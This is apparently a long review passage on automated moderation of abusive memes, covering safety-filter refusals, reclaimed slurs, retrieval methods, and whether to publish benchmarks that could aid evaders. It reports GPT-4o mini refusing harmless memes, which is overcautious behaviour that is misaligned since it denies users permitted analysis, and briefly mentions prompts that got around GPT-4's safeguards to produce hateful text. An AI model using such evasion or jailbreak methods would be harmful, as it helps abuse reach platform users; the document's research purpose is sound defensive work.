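A small detail can turn a harmless meme into an abusive one. One example in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* has the caption "shoot them" over a picture of boys holding video game controllers. If the boys were holding real guns, the same caption would be a call for violence. A filter that checks only the words would treat the two versions alike.

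In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) argue that OpenAI's filters made this kind of mistake. They gave GPT-4o mini 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training data and asked it to analyze the image, the text and the two together. Of the 487 usable responses, 144 were refusals to process the meme. That is about 30%, similar to the share of requests that OpenAI's server blocked in the work on ExPO-HM.

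To find out what had caused the refusals, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent each of the 144 images again without its caption and asked the model to analyze it. The model refused 72 images and accepted the other 72. The researchers attribute the original refusals to the image in the first group and to the text in the second, and conclude that separate filters block memes before the model can consider image and text together.

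The experiment supports the claim about images better than the claim about text. If the model refuses an image on its own, the caption cannot be the only cause. But the researchers never sent the captions alone, so a refusal caused by the combination would count as a refusal caused by text. They also changed the request from judging whether a meme was hateful to describing an image, and that change may have affected some results.

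Some of the refused memes were clearly acceptable, including a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing and a meme with a caption about India since independence. The paper's other example of a refused image shows Hitler, so a rule about photographs of real people might explain some of the refusals just as well as a hate filter does.

The study is less informative about how well GPT-4o mini judges the memes it agrees to assess. Its results table lists 113 hateful memes flagged and 12 missed, and 104 harmless memes flagged and 258 passed. The paper describes these counts as excluding refusals, but they add up to 487, so they appear to include refusals.

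The platform must also decide how to handle refusals. If it treats them as passes, some abuse will stay up, and if it treats them as flags, it will remove jokes about Leonardo DiCaprio.

### Slurs that a group has reclaimed

Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur aimed at them, using it to show pride or friendship. A detector that reacts to the word alone will flag posts that do this along with real attacks. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs, to test how often this happens. At least five members of the relevant community annotated each post, assuming its author was also a member. In about 59% of the posts, a majority of annotators judged that the slur was reclaimed.

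The researchers tested four models built for moderation: OpenAI's omni-moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. They compared these with four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and with Perspective. The audit appeared in November 2026, but most of these models date from 2024. The posts were plain text rather than memes.

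WildGuard flagged all the reclaimed uses as harmful and nearly all the derogatory ones, so it barely distinguished the two. WildGuard's makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, which may explain the result, but Chance and Chang point out that platforms increasingly reuse such tools for other purposes. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of two of the slurs at high rates.

To compare the models with the annotators, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

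κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If a model agrees with people on 60% of posts when chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. Perfect agreement gives 1. Across the three slurs, the models' values ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was worst for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, on which nearly every model did worse than chance. The people most likely to have acceptable posts removed would therefore include the people a rule against racist abuse is meant to protect.

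Chance and Chang tested a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use. For the models that answer in text, they added an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had made that assumption from the start, so with the original prompt these models had less information than the annotators. Chance and Chang did not test whether the surrounding conversation or the author's profile would help.

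The longer prompt improved F1 for GPT-4o, omni-moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard have fixed policies, so the researchers could not give them definitions. Even with the longer prompt, only GPT-4o and omni-moderation were right more often than a model that labelled every post as reclaimed.

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 when the researchers added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language was allowed. But the model did not become much better at telling reclaimed language from derogatory language. Its estimated probability of a violation fell for both, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones, which resembles the effect of raising the threshold for flagging a post.

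### Whether more knowledge will close the gap

Many researchers expect models to recognize implied abuse once they can look up missing context. In *MemeSense*, Adak, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) compare this to how people interpret a meme by recalling similar ones. Their system retrieves memes annotated with the relevant social and cultural background, which helps with images that have no text.

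Mei and colleagues used a simpler form of retrieval in their 2025 work on fine-tuning. The system finds the labelled memes most similar to a new one and lets them vote. The total is

y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ + … + yₖsₖ,

where *s* is a labelled meme's similarity to the new one, and *y* is 1 if the labelled meme is hateful and −1 if it is harmless. Suppose that the three nearest memes are a hateful one with similarity 0.9, a harmless one with 0.8 and a hateful one with 0.6. The total is 0.7, and because it is above zero, the system labels the new meme hateful.

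A platform can add memes to a library of labelled examples without retraining the model that uses it. After ordinary training on the Hateful Memes data, LLaVA correctly classified only 48.5% of HarMeme's COVID-19 memes. With the researchers' training method and a library of labelled HarMeme examples, it correctly classified 81.9%. In the reverse test, the gain on the Hateful Memes data was only about six percentage points. Benign confounders are probably part of the reason, since the meme most similar to a hateful one may be a harmless meme with the same picture.

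*MemeLogos* (2026) gives stronger evidence for combining retrieval with reasoning. In its main comparison, GPT-5.5 was right 87.0% of the time when it flagged a meme but found only 57.4% of the harmful ones. The best version of MemeLogos was right just as often when it flagged a meme, and it found 89.1% of the harmful ones. On a separate collection of memes about LGBTQ+ people, MemeLogos was right 77.5% of the time without having been trained on them, nearly as often as the best model that had been (78.1%).

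Chance and Chang argue that slang changes too fast for either a policy fixed in training or a definition in a prompt to keep up. This objection is weaker against retrieval, which they did not test, because a library can change daily. Wang and colleagues also found little sign that new memes were harder to classify. They collected 500 political memes posted on X between April and July 2025 and left their library of notes unchanged. With the notes, InternVL3-14B was right about 72.6% of the memes, close to its 73.0% on GOAT-Bench. Without them, it was right about 67.0%.

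*All Changes May Have Invariant Principles* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion with a system that retrieves descriptions of how people constructed past memes. The paper reports 81.1% accuracy. It attributes only 5% of the errors to entirely new designs and 60% to very simple images, such as Minecraft scenes in which plain cubes stand for people.

Results like these are good evidence that retrieval can keep up as jokes change in the normal way. They are weaker evidence about evasion, because people can deliberately switch to a new symbol, and a library, like a hash bank, helps only after someone adds the new entry. Adding it may take longer outside English. *Distinguishing Right from Wrong in Debates* (2026) describes models' ability to recognise cultural nuance in Chinese memes, and to retrieve knowledge about them, as underdeveloped.

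### When people disagree about the label

Informed people disagree about whether some memes are abusive, and more knowledge cannot settle those cases. GPT-4V flagged a meme about an immigrant that Lin and colleagues consider harmless, so they count the decision as an error. The model's explanation was that the meme stereotyped immigrants as demanding that their new country adopt their beliefs. Lin and colleagues suspect bias in the model, but some moderators would probably agree with its decision. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* labels a picture of a matchstick figure kicking a cigarette as harmful because it refers to smoking, though few platforms would treat a reference to smoking as abuse.

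Scores on the offensiveness task may reflect this problem. They stayed near 60% in both GOAT-Bench studies, and the best model that Mei and colleagues trained on the same collection reached only 64.8% on a related measure. The task defines offensive content broadly, as material that might provoke, offend or embarrass someone, so careful annotators could easily disagree about the same meme. But the collection is small, and understanding its memes requires knowledge of the 2016 election, so disputed labels may not be the main cause of the low scores.

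Most benchmarks leave out the memes that cause such disagreement. GOAT-Bench dropped those on which the linguist disagreed with the original label, and Adak and colleagues kept only memes that two annotators both considered harmful. *Small Cues, Big Consequences* used GPT-5.5 to label memes, had other models check the results, and discarded any label with a confidence below 0.9 before people reviewed the rest. Scores on these collections are therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle the disputed memes that a platform also receives.

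Some systems can at least generate both hateful and harmless readings of a meme. Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *EVL-MCoT*, had a language model write three explanations of why each meme was hateful and three of why it was harmless, then trained a classifier to weigh them against the picture. Accuracy on one Hateful Memes test set was 75.6% with three explanations of each kind, up from 67.4% with one. But the classifier is still trained to match whichever reading the original annotators chose.

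In the reclaimed-slur audit, even annotators from the same community sometimes disagreed, and members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group to insult one another. If five annotators split three to two, a detector that matches the majority perfectly still contradicts two of them. A platform can resolve such cases by writing a more specific rule, but it has to decide what to allow, because there is no existing answer for a model to look up.

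## Whether to publish benchmarks that could help evaders

Most public knowledge about evading moderation comes from researchers who tested detectors and published the results. Developers can use those results to repair their systems, but people who post abuse can read them too. Research that helps both sides is called dual-use, and several papers on abusive memes warn about it. The warnings are brief and untested. The danger these papers describe has changed more over the years than the remedy they propose.

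### From unfair moderation to evasion

Early on, researchers worried that platforms would remove too much. In *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) introduced HarMeme, the collection of COVID-19 memes behind several results described earlier. They warned that someone could use it to moderate memes unfairly because of biases, and that preventing this would require "intervention with human moderation". In *MOMENTA*, Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021) added memes about US politics and repeated the warning word for word.

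Unfair moderation was a realistic concern, because the HarMeme team had found a bias in their best model. The model labelled a harmless meme "very harmful", and their analysis traced the decision partly to Donald Trump's face. The collection contained many memes showing Trump, most of them labelled "very harmful", so the model had learned to treat his face as a sign of harm.

In *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes*, Hee, Chong and Lee (2023) described HatReD, a dataset that adds written explanations to hateful memes from Facebook's collection. They warned of a different danger, that malicious users might "reverse-engineer and create memes that go undetected" by systems trained on it. They had used the explanations only to interpret memes already flagged as hateful. As a remedy, they advised researchers and platforms to be cautious about training detectors on the explanations,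 rather than recommending human moderation.

GOAT-Bench then both warned of evasion and proposed human moderation as a remedy. Much of its ethics section closely follows HatReD's, including the measures to protect annotators and the passage on Facebook's licence, so Lin and colleagues probably adapted the warning too. That would explain their odd phrase about reverse-engineering memes, which looks like a shortened version of HatReD's sentence.

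Human review is a much better remedy for unfair moderation than for evasion. When a biased model flags a harmless meme, the flag can send it to a person who corrects the mistake, but a meme that evades the model is not flagged. On the invented platform described earlier, with the threshold at 0.7 and every abusive meme's score lowered by 0.2, the system flagged 45 abusive memes and 80 acceptable ones. Reviewers who checked all 125 flags perfectly would clear the 80 acceptable memes but never see the 55 abusive ones that had passed. To find those, they would have to search 9,875 unflagged memes, of which about one in 180 is abusive. User reports would reveal some of them.

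HatReD's remedy addresses the risk of evasion better. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers did much better when they had a detector's training data, so a public dataset is less useful for evasion if the target detector never trained on it. But advice not to train detectors on a dataset also makes it less useful to defenders, and the dataset's creators cannot easily enforce it. *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context* (Cao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) merged HatReD's explanations into its detector's training data.

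### What each part of a release gives away

A benchmark can include memes, labels, error analyses, trained models and attack code. Some of these would help an evader much more than others, so a single publication rule for all of them makes little sense.

Publishing ordinary abusive memes gives evaders very little. Pramanick and colleagues found theirs mainly through Google Image Search, and Cao and colleagues collected many of theirs from public pages on Instagram, Facebook and Reddit. Anyone who wants such memes can look in the same places. Defenders, however, need examples to measure a detector's accuracy. Cao and colleagues also mention the risk that someone could collect only the offensive memes and train a model to generate more.

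Altered memes that have already beaten a current detector are much more useful to evaders, who could post them unchanged or copy the method. In *EvoHarmBench*, about half of the final rewrites developed against one leading model also got past another. Jian and colleagues promised to release the full benchmark. It helps defenders measure how well moderators withstand repeated rewriting, but successful rewrites are riskier to publish than the original texts.

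Withholding a benchmark's human labels would be only a small obstacle to an evader who wants to train a practice detector, because the evader could label the data cheaply with a language model. In their replication of *HateBench*, Becker and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini label the original texts, and it agreed with the human annotators on 86.4% of them. They report spending $15 on OpenAI's models.

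Accurate human labels matter more to defenders, who need to know whether a detector performs equally well across groups. GPT-5-mini's F1 for hateful texts was 0.959 when they concerned Christians but only 0.754 when they concerned Asian people. An auditor who relied on its labels could mistake its uneven performance for the detector's. Evaders need less precision, because a detector they practise against can still be useful despite an occasional wrong label.

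Error analyses also tend to help defenders more than evaders. An evader who reads GOAT-Bench's account of the gas bill meme learns only that one old model missed one historical allusion, and people who make such memes already know that allusions can work. The same example gives developers a specific kind of mistake to fix. An up-to-date list of everything a particular platform's detector misses would be riskier to publish, because evaders could use it immediately.

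HatReD's explanations reveal even less, because people who make abusive memes already know what the memes mean. But Hee and colleagues also propose warning users who are about to share a flagged meme and explaining why it is hateful, which could help evaders a lot. Some people might reconsider, as Hee and colleagues hope, but others could keep changing the meme until the warning disappeared, without posting anything or risking their accounts. A platform could limit the number of warnings, but they would still reveal more about its detector than the dataset does.

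A trained detector is a better practice target than a dataset because anyone who downloads the detector can test as many alterations as they like, and nobody can limit their queries or suspend their account. This helps evaders most when a platform uses the downloaded model unchanged. If the platform uses a different model, many alterations that fool the downloaded one will fail, as they did when researchers practised on copied detectors in the *HateBench* experiments.

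Attack code is the hardest part of a release to judge because it is the most useful part for checking repairs to a detector, but also does the most to lower the skill an evader needs. It helps people who could not write it themselves, while skilled evaders can work from a paper's description, though this takes longer. Defenders can run the same attack on their own detector after each update, whereas a fixed list of past successful evasions soon becomes a poor test.

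### Whether openness leads to repairs

The main argument for publishing is that developers cannot fix faults they do not know about. This argument holds only if they fix the faults reasonably quickly once they know. Suppose that people post 1,000 abusive memes a week and 30% get past a detector. Researchers publish a weakness, and the share rises to 45% and stays there until the platform repairs the weakness eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, publication lets through 1,200 extra memes.

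If the repaired detector passes only 25%, it stops 50 memes a week that would have got through before anyone published the weakness. Offsetting the 1,200 extra memes would then take 24 weeks. A repair within two weeks would reduce the extra memes to 300 and the recovery time to six weeks. If evaders were about to find the weakness anyway, publication would do little harm and the repair would still help. The case for publishing therefore depends on how soon evaders would have found the weakness themselves and how fast the platform responds.

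Perspective's history is encouraging. Within about a year of the paper by Hosseini and colleagues, Perspective handled the same misspelled insults much better, though other alterations still evaded detection. The timing is consistent with the paper having prompted the improvement, but nobody has shown that it did.

The *HateBench* replication gives some evidence about generators, the models that write the hateful texts. Shen and colleagues had obtained 312 hateful texts from GPT-4 and 1,079 from GPT-3.5, partly with two prompts designed to get around the models' safeguards. When Becker and colleagues repeated the process, GPT-4 produced none and GPT-3.5 produced 455. Becker's team thinks OpenAI had blocked both prompts for GPT-4 and one for GPT-3.5. A company can make such changes because it runs the models on its own computers.

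Nobody can do the same for models that people have already downloaded. Becker and colleagues retested the same versions of four downloadable models from the original study, and all four again wrote hateful texts. The counts were higher than before, though different labelling may explain some of the increase. Downloadable detectors have the same limitation. A developer can publish a better version, but evaders can keep practising on the old one, which some websites may still be using.

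Openness also lets outsiders check published claims. Becker and colleagues could discover the inconsistent thresholds in the original study because Shen and colleagues had shared their labelled texts. But Shen and colleagues had not shared the outputs they excluded, which were mainly refusals. They excluded 703 outputs from a model called OPT, while Becker and colleagues excluded 24 in the replication. Becker and colleagues could not determine why the numbers differed because they did not have the original 703.

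Shen and colleagues also withheld the code for generating and labelling the texts and testing the detectors, so the replication team had to write its own. Three of the team's five members were students. The missing code slowed the team down but did not stop it, and would probably do the same to an evader with similar skills. It would be a bigger obstacle for someone who cannot program, though less of one now that AI models can write code.

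Secrecy also does little to protect a detector that outsiders can query, as Lowd and Meek's work on spam filters showed. If a platform hides its methods but still shows whether each post stays up, evaders can test posts to find weaknesses that honest researchers may never hear about.

### Whether withholding data stops anyone

The main argument for restraint is that public data helps people build substitute detectors to practise on. This has become easy, judging by the work on Singaporean memes. Cao and colleagues, five of whom had no institutional affiliation, assembled 112,277 memes. GPT-4V labelled most of them, for about $1,900 in total. Training the better of their two models took five hours on four graphics processors.

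The researchers tested the small model on 2,897 memes from four Instagram accounts excluded from the training data. GPT-4V had labelled these memes too, so the test measured how well the small model reproduced GPT-4V's judgments. Before training, the model had a 64% chance of scoring a randomly chosen offensive meme above a randomly chosen acceptable one. Training on general meme collections raised this to 76%, and adding memes and encyclopedia articles about Singapore raised it to 79%. Most of the gain came from collections that others had already published.

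These results support both sides of the argument. They show that public data lets a small group train a useful detector cheaply, and an evader could do the same. But with so many collections already available, withholding one more would make little difference. A researcher deciding whether to release a single dataset can reasonably conclude that it adds almost no risk, even if all the releases together have made evasion considerably easier.

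A substitute trained on public data may also differ from the platform's detector. When Pramanick and colleagues trained MOMENTA only on political memes, its macro-F1 on COVID-19 memes fell from 82.8 to 76.3, and in the reverse test it fell from 88.3 to 80.3. Kirk and colleagues found that memes online differ from those in Facebook's collection. A detector trained on a platform's own users' posts will probably make different mistakes from a substitute trained on public benchmarks, although the successful transfers in *EvoHarmBench* suggest that different models share many weaknesses.

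### What researchers have chosen to release

Researchers have made different choices even when they named the same danger.

| Study | Danger | Proposed remedy | Release described in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramanick and colleagues, HarMeme | Unfair moderation | Human moderation | Full data and code, for research only |
| Pramanick and colleagues, MOMENTA | Unfair moderation | Human moderation | Code and links to the memes |
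| Hee and colleagues, HatReD | Evasion | Caution about training detectors on the data | Explanations without Facebook's images |
| Lin and colleagues, GOAT-Bench | Evasion | Human moderation | Benchmark without Facebook's images |
| Cao and colleagues, Singaporean memes | Evasion and the training of malicious models | Signed agreement | Data, code and trained models |

HatReD and GOAT-Bench leave out Facebook's images to comply with Facebook's licence, so users have to get the images from Facebook and accept its terms. This adds a step for evaders as well, though neither paper presents it as a security measure.

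Cao and colleagues planned to share their dataset only with people who identified themselves and signed an agreement to use it solely for academic research. In the paper's abstract, however, they describe the dataset, code and trained models as open-sourced. The planned restriction also covers only the dataset, while the danger they describe is that someone could use their model to find offensive content that it fails to flag. Restricting the data but not the model would leave the more useful tool for evaders available to everyone.

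Becker and colleagues restrict access to their code, data and other files through Zenodo, a research repository. This matches the risk better because it also covers the tools. Such restrictions discourage casual misuse and record who received the files, which could help if they leak. They won't stop an evader who lies convincingly or gets a copy from someone else. They can also exclude legitimate users, such as journalists or volunteer moderators who have no university address.

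Conditions of use are also easy to lose as datasets are copied and combined. HarMeme's creators allowed only research use, yet Cao and colleagues list the data under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. For MOMENTA, Pramanick and colleagues released links instead of images so that a meme would drop out if its owner deleted it. The Singapore team nevertheless obtained 7,096 images, the full number in the COVID-19 and political collections combined, so either no memes had been deleted or complete copies were already circulating.

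Facebook's conditions face the same problem. The Singapore collection includes 12,139 memes from Facebook's Hateful Memes data, along with their images. If people can download the combined collection freely, they can get those images without accepting Facebook's agreement. Requiring an agreement on one website offers little protection when another researcher can republish the data elsewhere, legally or by accident.

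### Hidden tests, advance notice and open models

Keeping part of a benchmark hidden solves a different problem. Developers may train on a public test, deliberately or not, which makes their scores misleading. Cao and colleagues could not test their model on any of the existing general meme collections because they had trained it on all of them. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that GPT-4V had already seen GOAT-Bench's memes. They take its modest scores as a sign that it had not, but a model might have seen some of the memes and still scored poorly.

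The organisers of a hidden test keep the answers and score the models themselves. Hee and colleagues noted in 2023 that three of the six earlier meme collections they compared, including Facebook's, had unpublished test sets. Such tests may not stay hidden. GOAT-Bench contains 2,000 labelled memes that Lin and colleagues took from Facebook's "unseen" test samples.

Hiding only the labels does little against evasion, since evaders can usually recognise abuse without them. To deny evaders useful examples, the organisers would have to hide the altered memes as well. They could then publish each detector's results and a description of each class of alteration, which would let platforms compare products without receiving working evasions. But outsiders could not check the test for mistakes like the inconsistent thresholds in *HateBench*. Giving a few independent auditors access would reduce that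 problem.

Researchers can also warn a company before publishing. This is common practice in computer security, where a company may need time to write a fix and distribute it to customers. Advance warning suits specific faults in moderation systems, such as WeChat's failure to detect text in altered photos. If retraining takes a few weeks at most, as Carl Vondrick estimated, a short delay in publishing could often be enough time to fix such faults.

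Advance notice is less useful for a weakness that nobody knows how to fix. Extra training barely helped the small moderators in *EvoHarmBench*, and a few weeks' warning would not have changed that. Researchers also can't easily notify everyone affected when a weakness is common to most vision-language models. They could give the largest platforms time to prepare, but small websites would learn about it at the same time as evaders. Waiting for a complete fix before publishing could mean keeping the weakness secret indefinitely, while evaders discover it through trial and error.

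Openly released moderation models create the same conflict permanently, because anyone can download and keep LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma or WildGuard. Small websites can use moderation software they could not afford to develop, and researchers can inspect it, as Chance and Chang did. Evaders can also study these models in private. A website can make what they learn less useful by training the model further on its own unpublished data or adding a second detector, but many of the websites that most need a free model lack the staff to do either.

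The case for publishing is therefore strong for ordinary memes, careful human labels and error analyses. It is weaker for collections of alterations that still evade current detectors and for tools that produce them automatically. Restricting access to these collections and tools is reasonable if auditors and small platforms can get them. Trained detectors are harder to judge because releasing them benefits small websites but also poses the greatest risk to them.

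### The missing evidence

None of the warnings in these papers cites a case of someone using a published benchmark to get abusive memes past a platform. The closest real example is the QAnon followers who tried to defeat Facebook's text-reading software, but they were responding to news coverage of a tool that Facebook itself had publicised. Their behaviour therefore makes the warnings plausible but does not show that benchmarks contributed to evasion.

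The lack of a cited case is weak evidence that the danger is small. Evaders have no reason to say where they got an idea, and a platform that removes an altered meme may not know whether its maker read a paper, copied a friend or guessed. Someone who practised on a downloaded detector would leave no trace of having done so on the platform. But trial and error may work well enough for many evaders that benchmarks would matter little, even if they could help.

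Platforms could test part of this by hashing a set of altered memes before researchers release it, then counting matching posts for several months before and after publication. A sharp rise would suggest that people were copying the examples, especially if similar alterations outside the benchmark did not become more common. The platform could also record how long it took to catch the altered memes reliably, which would supply the missing figure for repair time. The count would still miss people who practise privately on a substitute detector.

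## Where human reviewers fit in the system

Lin and colleagues call human moderation essential for preventing evasion but do not specify which posts moderators should examine. Moderators cannot examine every post. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in the second quarter of 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. How much human review can do about evasion therefore depends on how posts reach reviewers.

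| Reviewer's task | What the reviewer sees | Whether a successful evasion can turn up there |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding uncertain cases | Posts with middling scores | No, because the software scored it as safe |
| Checking removals | Posts that the software took down | No |
| Hearing appeals | Decisions that a user contests | Only if someone reported the post and contests the decision to leave it up |
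| Answering user reports | Posts that a viewer objects to | Yes, if a viewer understands it and objects |
| Sampling passed content | Posts that the software left alone | Yes, but a small sample finds few |
| Investigating organised groups | Accounts, their posts and their links to each other | Yes, once there is a lead to follow |
| Writing rules and training examples | Cases that other reviewers have found | No, but this work can stop later ones |

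In the first two tasks, reviewers decide cases the software can't classify with confidence and correct its false alarms. In May 2023, for example, Meta's systems flagged a news video of a Pakistani politician's speech 45 times as possible incitement to violence. One reviewer found a violation and another did not. Specialists then decided that the video could stay up, and the Oversight Board later agreed. The software's flags led to all of this human review.

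### Which cases a model hands over

Deferral means that a model hands over the cases it is likely to get wrong. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), which surveys ways for people and models to share decisions, gives the basic cost rule. For each post, the cost is

(1 − *d*) × *M* + *d* × *H*,

where *d* is 0 if the machine decides and 1 if it defers, *M* is the cost of the machine's decision, and *H* is the cost of the human's. The system should defer whenever it expects *H* to be lower than *M*.

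Suppose we assign a loss of 10 units to leaving an abusive meme up, 10 to removing an acceptable one, and 1 to a human review, including the reviewer's time and occasional mistakes. If the model's estimated probability of abuse is *p*, leaving the meme up has an expected loss of 10*p*, and removing it has an expected loss of 10(1 − *p*).

| Model's estimate of the chance of abuse | Expected cost of leaving it up | Expected cost of removing it | Cost of review | Cheapest choice |
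|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 | 9.7 | 1 | Leave it up |
| 40% | 4 | 6 | 1 | Send it to a reviewer |
| 97% | 9.7 | 0.3 | 1 | Remove it |

With these costs, the system defers every meme with an estimate between 10% and 90%. This amounts to setting two thresholds, as platforms typically do. If missing an abusive meme cost 50 units instead, the lower threshold would fall to 2%, and the first meme in the table would also go to a reviewer.

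Lykouris and Weng object to fixed thresholds for two reasons. First, an average can hide a lot of variation. If some kinds of post are nearly always mildly harmful and others are usually harmless but occasionally terrible, a reviewer's time may be better spent on the second kind, even if its average score is further from the borderline. Second, the numbers of posts and available reviewers fluctuate. A fixed threshold overloads the queue at busy times, and at quiet times it leaves the software to make mistakes that idle reviewers could have prevented.

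Their alternative compares two losses for each post. The first is the expected harm from an automatic decision over the total time that people will be viewing the post. The second is the congestion that another review would add for future posts, which the system estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. If the first loss, suitably weighted, is larger, the system sends the post to a reviewer. In their model, relying only on software or only on people produces an average loss that grows at least in proportion to *ℓ*, the longest time that a post attracts viewers, while under their rule the average loss grows no faster than the square root of *ℓ*. The model assumes that reviewers always judge a post correctly.

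Every version of deferral depends on the model's estimate, which is what an evader changes. If an alteration lowers the estimate for an obviously abusive meme from 97% to 3%, the rule leaves the meme up, and the skipped review counts as a benefit. Better deferral therefore helps with memes the model is uncertain about, but a successful disguise makes the model confident in the wrong answer. Developers can compare the decisions of both people and the model with correct labels, and train a system to recognise where people do better. This might teach it to defer memes that resemble known disguises, but someone has to find and label examples of those disguises first.

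### What evasion does to the review queue

A hypothetical platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 are abusive. Its software removes 7,000 of the abusive posts, sends 2,000 to reviewers and misses 1,000. It also removes 1,000 acceptable posts and sends another 19,000 to reviewers. Evaders then find an alteration that makes the software score as safe 30% of the 9,000 abusive posts it previously removed or sent to reviewers.

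| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts that the software removes | 7,000 | 4,900 |
| Abusive posts that reviewers see | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Abusive posts that the software misses | 1,000 | 3,700 |
| Acceptable posts that the software removes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable posts that reviewers see | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| Share of the review queue that is abusive | 9.5% | 6.9% |

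Even perfect reviewers can remove only the 1,400 abusive posts in their queue, and doubling their number would not affect the 3,700 outside it.

The platform might not notice that altered memes are evading its software. The software removes 30% fewer abusive posts than before, and reviewers find 30% fewer in the queue. Both figures would have fallen by the same amount if people had posted 30% less abuse. A manager who saw only the flagged content could reasonably conclude that moderation was working and cut the number of reviewers.

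Reviewers can tell evasion from a drop in abuse by checking a random sample of the posts the software passes. After the evasion begins, the software passes 973,700 posts, 3,700 of them abusive, so a sample of 1,000 will contain about four abusive posts. Before the evasion, it would have contained about one. If people had instead posted 30% less abuse, it would usually contain one or none.

But a check of 1,000 posts is too small to be reliable. By chance, more than a quarter of such checks would find two or fewer abusive posts after the evasion began, and more than a quarter would have found two or more before it. With 10,000 posts, the expected numbers are about 38 after the evasion began and 10 before it, which are hard to confuse. Checking that many would increase the work of a queue of 20,400 by about half.

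Random checks are also an inefficient way to remove abuse. Reviewers would look at about 263 passed posts for each abusive one, compared with about 15 in the queue. The main benefit of random checks is that they give an estimate of how much abuse the software misses, but that estimate is too low if reviewers don't recognise the disguise.

### Finding what the software passed

User reports cover far more of the passed posts, because any viewer can report one. If users reported only 10% of the missed abuse on the invented platform, reviewers would receive 370 abusive posts that the software had scored as safe. They would also have to sort through reports of posts that someone merely disliked. A viewer targeted by a meme may understand it better than a reviewer would, and can sometimes explain a reference that both the reviewer and the software missed.

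*EvoHarmBench* provides good evidence that user reports catch evasion, because its original texts had all escaped moderation until users reported them. But it doesn't measure how many similar texts went unreported. Reports are least useful for a coded meme in a group whose members all enjoy it, because the people who understand the meme don't want to report it. Reports also achieve little if the platform handles them badly, as Meta did with the six reports about the Holocaust-denial cartoon.

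A platform can also have reviewers check the passed posts that the most people see. Suppose the most popular 1% of passed posts receive half of all views, and abuse is as common among them as elsewhere. Reviewers who checked these 9,737 posts would find about 37 of the 3,700 abusive ones, about as many as in a random check of the same size. But the abusive posts found among the popular ones would account for about half of all views of the missed abuse, compared with about 1% for those found at random.

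This makes reach a sensible guide to where reviewers can prevent the most exposure, particularly if they check posts as soon as they start to spread. It is a poor guide to abuse that someone sends to a single victim or shares in a small group. A check limited to popular posts also cannot estimate the total amount of missed abuse. To do both jobs, a platform can give every post some chance of selection but favour the popular ones. It then estimates the total number of abusive posts as

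1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂ + … + 1/*p*ₙ,

where *n* is the number of abusive posts that reviewers find, and each *p* is the chance that the platform had of selecting that post. An abusive post with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as a thousand.

Investigators start from a single discovery and look for others connected to it. Suppose 300 accounts each produced nine of the 2,700 newly disguised posts. About three of the four abusive posts in the small random check would be disguised. If those three came from different accounts, searching the accounts would turn up 27 disguised posts. If the accounts also belonged to the same group, where members exchanged advice on avoiding removal, investigators might find most of the rest and learn how the alteration worked.

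Groups have organised to evade moderation, as with the edited Christchurch videos and the QAnon memes. An investigator who followed a group's discussions could warn a platform about an alteration before it spread. Investigation is less useful against thousands of unconnected people who each think of the same misspelling. Belonging to a group is also weak evidence that a particular member has posted abuse.

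### Returning the findings to the model

After a reviewer removes a meme that got past the software, the next one made the same way will probably get past too, unless the platform adds the picture to its bank of known abusive images, clarifies a rule or retrains the model. Platforms already use reviewers' decisions as training data. Lykouris and Weng point out that the model then gets labels only for the posts it sends to reviewers, a flaw they call selective sampling. On the invented platform, the reviewers' labels would include 1,400 abusive posts that the software had already flagged and none of the 2,700 disguised ones. Retraining on those labels alone would teach the model little about the disguise.

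One way around this is to pay people to attack the model. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) tested this on text over four rounds in *Learning from the Worst*. They started with a model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public collections of hateful and toxic text. Twenty trained annotators then wrote entries meant to fool it and were told immediately whether they had succeeded. After each round, the researchers trained a new model on data that included the new entries, and the annotators attacked that one.

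From the second round onwards, annotators created half of the entries by changing an existing text just enough to reverse its correct label, for example by redirecting an attack from an ethnic group to the local council. The resulting pairs serve the same purpose as benign confounders for memes. The final dataset has 41,255 entries, 54% of them hateful.

| Round | Entries | Source of the annotators' ideas | Hateful entries missed | Other entries wrongly flagged | All errors |
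|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | Their own creativity | 49.2% | 64.6% | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | A list of known weaknesses | 29.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | Real hateful posts | 35.1% | 20.5% | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | Forums hostile to an assigned group | 31.7% | 23.7% | 27.7% |

The overall error rate halved, but the share of hateful entries the model missed matters more for evasion. That share fell sharply after the first retraining and was never that low again. All of the later improvement in the overall rate came from flagging fewer acceptable texts. Even the first drop is partly an effect of the method, because annotators wrote the altered copies without feedback from the model, so those copies would have been less likely to fool it. But the annotators were also getting better at the task, so a steady miss rate could still mean the model was improving.

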